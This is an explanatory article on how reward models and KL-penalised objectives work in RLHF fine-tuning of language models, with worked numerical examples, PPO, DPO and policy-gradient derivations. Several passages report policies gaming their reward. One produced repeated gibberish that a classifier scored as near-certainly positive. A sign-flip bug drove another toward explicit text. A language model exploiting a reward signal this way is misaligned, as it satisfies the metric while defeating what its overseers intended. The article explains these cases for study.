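# How reward models are used in RLHF fine-tuning of language models

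## The models involved and how a reward model is trained

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements of their output. People compare a language model's responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each response a score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the language model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Researchers first developed the approach for simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to turn the larger GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.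 Labellers for that paper preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original, 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The InstructGPT recipe has three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example responses, then training the reward model, then optimising the language model against the reward model's scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) still treat this recipe as the standard one in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

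### Tokens and the probability of a response

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. GPT-2's list has 50,257 entries. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. To write a response, the software draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. It repeats this until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit.

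The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the tokens in a three-token response have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. This product becomes extremely small for responses of a few hundred tokens, so implementations add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead. Here the sum is −0.69 − 0.92 − 2.30 = −3.91, which is the logarithm of 0.02.

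The letter π stands for *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In RLHF, the policy is the language model being trained. In Ouyang and colleagues' setup, each episode consists of one prompt, one response from the policy, and one reward.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to answer, using prompts paired with good responses. For a prompt x and example response y, training reduces the loss −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y. That probability is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum and the loss has one term per token. Each update raises the probability of the token that the human writer used next.

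For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model on about 13,000 prompts, going through them 16 times. The loss on held-out examples stopped improving after the first pass, which would usually be a reason to stop training. But human ratings kept improving, so they continued and chose the final SFT model by its reward model score.

Good example responses for a model to imitate are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct response to copy. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one. A comparison also includes a response judged worse, which an example to imitate lacks.

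### From a language model to a scoring network

Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers to rate responses from 1 to 10. Two competent labellers would use the scale differently, and their ratings drifted over the course of training as the responses changed, so the team switched to comparisons and asked labellers to pick the best of four responses. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

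The network that learns from these choices is a language model with a different last layer. At each token position, a language model computes a hidden state, a vector of numbers that depends on all the text up to that point. The last layer ordinarily converts this vector into one number for each token on the list. To build a reward model, engineers replace that layer with one that has a single output. In the larger GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used, the hidden state has 1,280 entries, so the new layer needs only 1,280 weights, one per entry, whereas the old layer produced 50,257 outputs. The new layer's weights start at random values, while the rest of the network starts with the language model's trained weights.

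The reward model reads the prompt and response together and computes the score from the hidden state at the final token, which can depend on the whole response. The network also produces outputs at earlier positions, but the standard recipe discards them, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026).

Training normally adjusts the network beneath the new layer as well. Lambert writes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the most common practice is to train for a single pass over the data, because reward models overfit quickly. The 72-billion-parameter reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is an existing chat model with one linear layer on top, also trained for one pass over human preference pairs. Longer schedules gave worse results.

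### The pairwise loss

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all reward models borrow it from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers one response to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

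The function σ, the sigmoid, converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller made:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores two responses to the same prompt at 2 and 1, and the labeller preferred the first. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of that preference is σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeller had preferred the second response, the predicted probability would be 0.27 and the loss would be 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69 whichever response the labeller preferred.

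The size of the correction depends on the same numbers. In the first case, the slope of the loss is −0.27 with respect to the chosen score and +0.27 with respect to the rejected one, so a training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down equally hard. In the second case, where the model had the order wrong, the slopes are −0.73 and +0.73, so the push is stronger. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing.

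Ziegler and colleagues had four options per question, so they used a more general formula. The probability of a choice is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all four options. With two options, this reduces to the formula above. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings, which they split into pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each response appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch.

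The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 fit the labeller's choice as well as 2 and 1. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so one could even add 10 to every score for one prompt and subtract 3 from every score for another without changing the loss. A score of zero therefore does not mark a response as acceptable, and the loss alone does not justify ranking a response to one prompt above a response to a different prompt. Practitioners set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0, while Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled theirs to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's responses. Rescaling matters more than shifting because it changes the gaps between scores, which the loss does determine. Widening a gap from 1 to 2 raises the predicted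 probability that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring response from 0.73 to 0.88.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses that the score is not the probability that the answer is correct. Getting a probability requires the difference between two scores, although Lambert at one point describes reward models as giving the probability that a text is "of high quality".

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well their reward models predicted people's preferences by dividing their labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models picked the preferred response in 72.4% of pairs from labellers whose judgements they had trained on, and in 69.6% of pairs from the others. Two labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a labeller's choice almost as well as another labeller would. The older labels of Ziegler and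 colleagues were even noisier. On best-of-four questions, where chance gives 25%, two labellers made the same choice 38% of the time for the sentiment of a story continuation and 46% for summaries. A reward model trained with little compute can be much less accurate than the labels allow. The one in *OR Else* (2026), which trains only a small head on a frozen one-billion-parameter model, correctly ordered 60–61% of the pairs in its own training data.

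### One training step

The third stage usually uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and four networks. Two of the networks learn and two stay frozen, meaning that the system runs them but never changes their weights (He, Zhang and colleagues, *HetRL*, 2025).

| Network | Usual starting point | What it computes | Do its weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The SFT model | The response, and a probability for each token | Yes |
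| Reference model | A copy of the SFT model | Its own probability for each of the same tokens | No |
| Reward model | A language model trained on comparisons | One score for the whole response | No |
| Value model | Often the reward model | A prediction, at each token, of the reward to come | Yes |

A single step runs as follows.

1. The system draws a batch of prompts. They need no human labels.
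2. The policy writes a response to each prompt. Such a sampled response is a rollout.
3. The reward model reads each prompt with its response and returns a score.
4. The reference model reads the same response and computes how probable each token would have been before RLHF began. It writes nothing itself, although diagrams often suggest otherwise, as Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* warns about its own. The comparison supplies a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The value model makes its predictions at this point too.
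5. PPO combines these numbers into a loss, computes from it how each weight should change, and updates the policy and the value model.

The updated policy then generates the next batch of responses. Ziegler and colleagues ran 2 million episodes, each consisting of a prompt and one response. For summarisation they used batches of 512, which makes about 3,900 rounds.

The human judgement, the reward model's score and the policy's loss are easily confused. The judgement is a person's choice between texts, usually made before policy training begins. The score is the reward model's prediction about such choices, and during policy training it is computed for responses that no person has read. The policy's loss is a formula that combines the score, as a plain number, with the policy's own log-probabilities. The reward model is trained with a separate, pairwise loss, which is not used to update the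 policy. A rising average score during policy training therefore shows only that the policy has found responses the reward model rates highly. New human comparisons are needed to tell whether people like those responses better.

### Why the reward model is separate and frozen

The policy and the reward model often start as near-copies of the same language model, so they can in principle share one network with two output layers. Ziegler and colleagues tried this several times. They hoped that training the policy would also improve the reward model, that a reward model that improved alongside the policy would be harder to exploit, and that a single pass through a shared network would save computation. They could not make it work, which they attributed to having at most 60,000 human labels but 2 million training episodes for the policy. To keep the reward model from deteriorating under so many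 policy updates, they had to repeat the labels many times, and it overfitted to them. This explanation is the team's own diagnosis rather than the result of a controlled comparison, but separate networks became the norm.

Because the reward model is separate from the policy, the two can differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models for policies of up to 175 billion parameters, partly to save computation and partly because training the largest reward models could be unstable.

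Developers can freeze the reward model while the policy trains or keep retraining it. Ziegler and colleagues retrained theirs 19 times during a run, using fresh labels, so that it would keep up with the policy's changing responses. This helped with summarisation, but interleaving labelling with training made the system hard to debug, and label quality suffered. They recommended working in batches instead: collecting labels, training the reward model, freezing it while the policy trains, then repeating the cycle with labels on the new policy's responses. Within each round, a given response keeps the same score, so any change in the average score comes from the policy.

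More recent work has revisited whether the reward model should be a separate network and whether it should stay fixed during reinforcement learning. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) puts a text-generation layer and a scoring layer on one base model and trains them together on preference pairs. During reinforcement learning, it adds separate small sets of trainable weights for the policy and the value model, so updates to one do not overwrite the other. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) keeps two networks but updates the reward model throughout reinforcement learning, feeding it the policy's hidden states. According to a technical blog, *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 evaluates its own outputs on tasks that are hard to check automatically.

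Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) addressed the 2019 failure most directly in *URPO*, training one 7-billion-parameter model as both writer and judge. The model has no scoring layer and writes its scores as text. Each batch held equal shares of preference rankings, open-ended instructions, and mathematics and coding problems with automatically checked answers, so the judging data could not be swamped. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, the combined model scored 44.84, against 42.24 with a separate frozen judge that also wrote its scores as text and 36.40 with a conventional single-number reward model. On another base model, Qwen3-8B, however, the combined version and the separate judge came out level in mathematics. The combined model also still needed human preference data; without it, its accuracy as a judge on the RewardBench test fell to 62.39, far below the separate judge's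 83.55.

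## The training objective: reward minus a penalty for drift

Training a policy only to maximise the reward model's average score would give a poor result, because the best policy would answer each prompt with the highest-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly, since any probability left on the second-best response lowers the average. They also list work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which models trained to maximise reward lost fluency and variety.

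RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the frozen reference model:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here E[r(x, y)] is the average score over the training prompts x and the responses y that the policy π generates for them. The positive number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

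### Measuring drift

For a single prompt, the divergence of the policy from the reference model is

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where the sum runs over every possible response. The logarithm is positive for a response that training has made more likely and negative for one that it has made less likely. Each logarithm counts in proportion to how often the policy writes that response. Single terms can be negative, but the sum never is, and it equals zero only when the two distributions agree on every response. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

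Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. With β set to 1, a policy identical to the reference model earns an average reward of 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.70 and has no penalty. A policy that always answers C earns a reward of 3, but its divergence from the reference model is log(1 / 0.1) = 2.30 nats, so its reward minus the penalty is also about 0.70. A policy between these two does better than either.

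### The policy that maximises the objective

The divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, so the penalty can go inside the reward. Each response then has a penalised reward:

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Before training, the policy equals the reference model, the logarithms are zero and the penalised rewards are the plain scores 0, 1 and 3. Moving probability from A to C raises the objective. As C becomes more likely, though, its logarithm grows and its penalised reward falls, while that of A rises. No further move helps once all three are equal. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, derives the same condition with a Lagrange multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the penalised reward to the same constant for every response and solving for the policy gives the optimum:

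π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

In the example with β = 1, the products for A, B and C are 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.500, 0.4 × e¹ = 1.087 and 0.1 × e³ = 2.009. Dividing each by their sum, 3.596, gives the optimal probabilities 0.139, 0.302 and 0.559. The average reward is 1.98 and the divergence from the reference model is 0.70 nats, so the objective is 1.28. The penalised rewards are also 1.28 each (0 + 1.28 for A, 1 + 0.28 for B and 3 − 1.72 for C).

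Equal penalised rewards do not by themselves prove that this is the maximum. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) has a compact proof. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* gives r = β log(π* / π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective makes π_ref cancel, which leaves, for each prompt,

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

Only the second term depends on the policy. A divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the policy equals π*, and any other policy scores lower by β times its divergence from π*. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore equivalent to matching the target distribution π*. In the example, β log Z is 1.28 and the policy that always answers C has a divergence of 0.58 nats from π*, so it scores 0.70.

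Nobody can compute that target directly for a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Even at 24 tokens, GPT-2 has roughly 10¹¹³ possible continuations. Training instead uses a sample of responses and may stop well short of the optimum.

### What beta controls

A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model in pursuit of reward.

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
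|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.427 | 0.417 | 0.156 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.139 | 0.302 | 0.559 | 1.98 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.067 | 0.921 | 2.83 | 1.88 |

As β grows without limit, the optimal policy approaches the reference model. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response the reference model could produce. The reference probability is a factor in the formula, so a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its score. Language models seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, but Zhao notes that the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small.

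The table also shows diminishing returns. Lowering β from 5 to 1 raises the reward by 1.09 and adds 0.68 nats of drift, while lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the reward by only 0.85 and adds 1.18 nats. At each optimum, β equals the reward gained per nat from allowing slightly more drift.

Adding 10 to all three scores multiplies each product and Z by the same factor, so the optimum does not change. This holds even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt, so the arbitrary zero point of a reward model's scores does not affect the optimum.

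Scaling the scores does change the optimum, because rewards enter the formula only as r / β. Doubling them to 0, 2 and 6 at β = 1 gives the same optimum as keeping the original scores and using β = 0.5. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues, whose rescaled scores had variance 1, used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. At β = 0.1, a score one standard deviation higher than another response's multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, at the optimum.

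### The first large test

Ziegler and colleagues tried this objective in 2019 on a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. In their style experiments, the model read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote the next 24. Labellers picked the most positive and happy of four continuations or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive. For each task, the team trained a reward model on 5,000 of these choices and then trained the policy. They adjusted β during the policy's training to hold the divergence near 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness.

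On 1,024 test excerpts, a majority of three labellers preferred the trained policy to the untuned model 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Training with 20,000 comparisons instead of 5,000 made almost no difference. The policy trained on human choices beat one trained on a ready-made classifier of Amazon reviews in 77% of contexts. Ziegler and colleagues caution that the same pool of labellers provided both the training data and the final evaluations. The results therefore show that the policy learned to satisfy those labellers, whose preferences may differ from what the researchers wanted.

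Because the labellers judged only style, Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, which made the penalty part of the task's definition. The penalty also kept the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores were reliable.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" measured how much reward a policy could gain at a given divergence from the reference model, using a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and a review classifier as the reward. Because the reward was known, it was possible to estimate the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r / β). As divergence increased, reward rose and the samples became less natural. After 2 million training episodes, the policies still got clearly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence, though longer training closed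 most of the gap. The policies kept gaining reward at larger divergences, but estimating the optimum there by sampling required too much computation.

Without a penalty, the policy produced gibberish. It continued three unrelated story openings with the same string, "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such text a mean score of about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that a review is positive.

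Ziegler and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The output varied a little more and was still nonsense. An identity given in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) helps to explain why:

−KL(π, π_ref) = H(π) + E[log π_ref(y | x)]

H(π) is the policy's entropy, and the second term is the average log-probability that the reference model assigns to the policy's responses. An entropy bonus supplies only the first term, so it lacks the second term's penalty on responses the reference model would almost never write, such as a string of repeated adverbs.

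An accident during the same project showed that fluent output under a KL penalty is not evidence that the reward is right. A bug in the code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the net effect was to train for negative sentiment while still keeping the policy close to natural language. In terms of the formula, the target became π_ref × exp(−r / β), which for the three-response example at β = 1 puts 77% of the probability on A, the worst response. The labelling instructions told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

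### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for the optimum as Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising probabilities in light of evidence. The reference model is the prior, π* is the posterior, and the factor exp(r / β) is the evidence, which is weaker when β is large. In the example, the reference model makes C one fifth as likely as A. At β = 1, the reward gap of 3 multiplies those odds by e³, about 20, so C ends up four times as likely as A. At β = 5, the same gap multiplies the odds by only 1.8, and C remains less likely than A.

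On this reading, training is a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by adjusting the parameters of a simpler distribution to minimize its divergence from the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the equivalence and notes that the basic justification of variational inference uses the same mathematics.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for the problem. Maximising reward without a KL term degrades the model, while generative distributional control achieves comparable results even though it cannot be rewritten as reward maximisation. That method matches a target distribution using the divergence in the opposite direction. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. They acknowledge the objection that for tasks such as translation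 a user wants only the single best output, but reply that a full distribution lets one measure the model's uncertainty and that the single most probable output is often poor.

In practice, the two descriptions of RLHF share an objective and an optimum, so choosing between them doesn't change any prediction about a given run. The Bayesian description is still useful for separating two possible faults in a disappointing policy, which need different fixes. The target may be bad because the reward or β is wrong, or the policy may have failed to reach a good target. The Bayesian description also suggests other ways to reach the same target, such as sampling from the unmodified reference model and discarding unacceptable responses.

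Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little help in choosing settings. It also does not explain why, as other researchers observed during RLHF, average reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts the same interpretation but reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has drifted a set distance.

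### Does the objective itself reduce diversity?

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the variety of the original model. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) start from the same formula but argue that, at commonly used settings, the optimum has little variety, so even a perfect training algorithm would produce a repetitive model. "Mode collapse" means concentrating on one kind of output when several would be equally good.

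Their argument compares two responses to the same prompt. Z cancels, leaving

log(π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

Suppose the reference model assigns two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, the higher-reward response becomes e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. This effectively eliminates the other response, even if it is a good answer that scored only slightly lower.

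If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the ratio is the same as in the reference model. For example, if B and C both scored 3, B would remain four times as likely as C at every β, so weakening the penalty could never make C more likely relative to B. Such ties are typical in training on automatically checked answers, where every correct answer earns 1. Learned reward models rarely give exact ties, so for RLHF the exponential effect of small score differences is the more serious concern.

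When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which response is more likely. In the original example, C becomes more likely than B when β falls below 2 / log 4, or about 1.44. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β as a knob for choosing between rare responses with high rewards and common ones with lower rewards. Both kinds of response stay likely only when β is near the value that makes them equally likely.

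*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows that if the reference model gives every response some probability, so does the optimum, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This appears to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues' result, but both results are correct and use different definitions of collapse. Under the first definition, a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is still available, even though no user will ever see it. GX-Chen and colleagues' criterion, that all high-reward responses should have high probability, is the relevant one for the variety of a model's actual output.

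It is less certain how much real runs suffer from this, because the argument concerns the end point of training, which Ziegler and colleagues' policies had not reached after 2 million episodes. Researchers also disagree about the cause and how to fix it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the average-reward term, which the KL penalty only opposes, and proposes dividing each reward by the policy's current probability of that outcome. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with automatically checked answers and recommend changing the divergence instead. A popular alternative is the reversed penalty, KL(π_ref, π), which is reputed to keep all of the original model's modes. GX-Chen and colleagues find that it does not necessarily do so in reward maximisation. Its optimum has a different shape but can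 also concentrate on one answer when β is small, and it too preserves the reference model's probability ratio between equally rewarded responses.

Their own remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), leaves the penalty alone and edits the rewards. The user sets a threshold for a good response. Among the sampled responses that pass it, the algorithm picks as its anchor z the one with the highest reference probability, and gives every good response y a new reward:

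r(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

The added term exactly offsets the reference model's preference for the anchor, so all good responses become equally likely at the optimum. With a threshold of 1 in the three-response example, B is the anchor. At β = 1, C's reward changes from 3 to 1 + log 4 = 2.39, and the optimal probabilities become 0.187, 0.407 and 0.407. The method discards the fact that C scored much higher than B, so it suits tasks where all responses above the threshold are about equally good.

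GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. Under the ordinary objective, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already produced more often. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often. When rewards are equal, the optimum of the ordinary objective keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that ratio was already extreme, the training process must have contributed to the collapse.

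A test on creative questions is closer to RLHF because it used a learned reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B. MARA scored about the same as RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO, on the training reward (15.42 against 15.56) and higher on a second reward model not used in training (1.45 against 1.28). The average number of functionally distinct answers rose from 3.88 to 4.14, a difference of about one standard error. Combining MARA with the reversed penalty raised it more clearly, to 4.62, so the choice of divergence seems to have made some difference. But on a measure of diversity based on the answers' meaning, both versions scored lower than the base model (0.186 and 0.193 against 0.220).

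### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for the optimum also makes it possible to skip the separate reward model, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed. Solved for the reward, it reads r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x), so any policy can be treated as the optimum for some reward, and its log-ratios to the reference model reveal that reward up to a constant. The constant depends only on the prompt and cancels when one compares two responses to it. In the three-response example at β = 1, the log-ratios of C and B are 1.72 and −0.28, and their difference of 2 is exactly the difference between the scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the reward model's scores:

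loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))])

Training then uses the human comparisons directly, without reinforcement learning or sampling from the policy. Each step raises the policy's probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and Zhao shows that the update is strongest when the policy, relative to the reference model, still favors the rejected response. But the policy itself must now represent the preferences that a reward model would have learned. Liu and colleagues consider DPO most attractive when the policy is flexible enough to do this. They think an explicit reward model may be better when comparisons are scarce or the assumed model of human choice is wrong.

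## How a score becomes a change in the weights

The objective defines the best policy. To move towards it, training needs the gradient, which is the rate at which the objective changes as each weight increases. Supervised training computes gradients by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the loss back to the weights. In RLHF, backpropagation cannot run all the way from the reward model's score to the policy's weights, because the tokens that the reward model scores are randomly sampled from the policy.

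### Why gradients do not pass through the reward model

The policy's probabilities change smoothly with its weights, but the sampled response changes in jumps. Suppose a small change in one weight raises the probability that the next token is "good" from 0.30 to 0.31. In most draws, the response and its score stay the same. Occasionally the change results in a different token, and the score jumps. Neither case provides a gradient for updating the weight. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) cites this obstacle as its reason for estimating gradients with reinforcement learning.

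Some researchers replace the sampled token with a smooth substitute so that the gradient of the reward can reach the language model. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) does this for speech synthesis, where a language model writes tokens that stand for sounds. It uses Gumbel-Softmax, a continuous approximation to sampling a token, and trains the model directly on the reward's gradient. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) works with diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions in a text. It gives the reward model a blend of the candidate tokens' vectors. This blend may not resemble any real token, so the method mixes it with sampled tokens in proportions that depend on how uncertain the language model is.

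Ordinary RLHF treats the score as a plain number, so anything that returns a number can supply the reward, including a program that checks answers. But the number doesn't indicate which change to the response would have raised the score.

### The policy gradient

For one prompt, the expected reward is the sum of π(y | x) × r(x, y) over all responses. The score of a given string does not depend on the policy's weights, so only the probabilities change when the weights do:

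∇J = Σ r(x, y) × ∇π(y | x)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. A standard identity turns this sum over every possible response into an average that sampling can estimate. The gradient of log π is ∇π / π, so ∇π = π × ∇log π, and therefore

∇J = Σ π(y | x) × r(x, y) × ∇log π(y | x) = E[r(x, y) × ∇log π(y | x)]

The policy gradient is the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the policy's weights. To estimate it, the system samples a response from the policy, finds the direction of weight change that would make that response more likely, and multiplies this direction by the score. A negative score reverses the direction. The average of these results over many responses approximates the gradient. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, uses this estimate directly.

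The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient can be computed by backpropagating through the policy alone. In Lambert's code, the loss for a response is the negative of its log-probability times its reward or advantage. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss with a weight of 1 on every example response. Unlike the supervised loss, the reward-weighted loss does not measure progress.

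In the three-response example from the previous section, three adjustable numbers called logits, one for each response, can stand in for the network. The probability of a response is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the three logits. The policy gradient for each logit then simplifies to π(y) × (r(y) − J), where J is the expected reward, which starts at 0.70.

| Response | Score | Probability | Gradient of its logit | Probability after a step of size 1 |
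|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.35 | 0.379 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.12 | 0.485 |
| C | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 × (3 − 0.7) = 0.23 | 0.135 |

The expected reward rises from 0.70 to 0.89. C's logit rises the most, but its probability grows by only 0.035, while B's grows by 0.085. C is by far the best response, but it has little influence on the average because the policy writes it only one time in ten. A response that the policy almost never writes has almost no influence, even if its score would be very high.

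In a real network, the probabilities of all responses depend on the same weights, so raising the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. This is how training on some prompts can alter behaviour on prompts that were not used in training.

### Baselines and advantages

The gradient in the table is an average over all three responses, but training estimates it from samples. Sampling C changes the three logits by −1.5, −1.2 and 2.7. Sampling B changes them by −0.5, 0.6 and −0.1. Although A is the worst response, sampling it changes nothing because its score is 0. Weighted by how often each response is sampled (0.1 for C, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for A), these updates average to the correct gradient, but none of them resembles it.

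The arbitrary zero point of a reward model's scores can make this noise much worse. If the scores were 10, 11 and 13, every sampled response, including A, would get a strong push upwards. The expected gradient would stay the same, because B and C would get strong pushes too, but the variance of a single-sample update, summed over the three logits, would rise from 1.16 to about 71.

The remedy is to subtract a baseline b, an estimate of the reward to be expected for the prompt, from every score. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the part that b contributes is

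E[b × ∇log π(y | x)] = b × Σ π(y | x) × ∇log π(y | x) = b × Σ ∇π(y | x) = b × ∇1 = 0

The second step uses the same identity as before, and the last uses the fact that the probabilities sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof holds only if b does not depend on which response the policy samples, though b may differ from prompt to prompt.

The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. With a baseline of 0.70, the advantages of A, B and C are −0.7, 0.3 and 2.3, so sampling A now makes A less likely. The variance of a single-sample update is 0.58, about half what it was with the original scores. Adding 10 to every score no longer affects the update.

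### What the KL penalty adds

With the KL penalty, the penalised reward r − β × log(π / π_ref) replaces the score. This reward depends on the policy's weights, so differentiating the objective adds the term −β × E[∇log π], which is zero by the argument just given for the baseline. The policy gradient therefore keeps the same form.

At the first step every log-ratio is zero, so the penalty doesn't change the gradient or the table above at any value of β. It takes effect from the second step. After the step in the table, with β = 1, the penalised rewards of A, B and C are 0.28, 0.81 and 2.70, and their average under the new policy is 0.86. B is now below average, so its logit gradient is −0.03. Without the penalty it would still be positive, at 0.05.

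At the optimum, all three responses have the same penalised reward, 1.28. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this property generation consistency in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*. With a baseline of 1.28, every advantage is zero, so no sample changes the policy. Without a baseline, the updates would average zero, but each one would still change the policy.

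*Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) restates it as matching β times a response's log-ratio to the reference model with the response's advantage, which here is its score minus the policy's average penalised reward. For C at β = 1, both are 1.72. The paper's algorithm trains the policy to reduce the squared difference between the two, and on fresh samples this gives the same gradient as the penalised objective.

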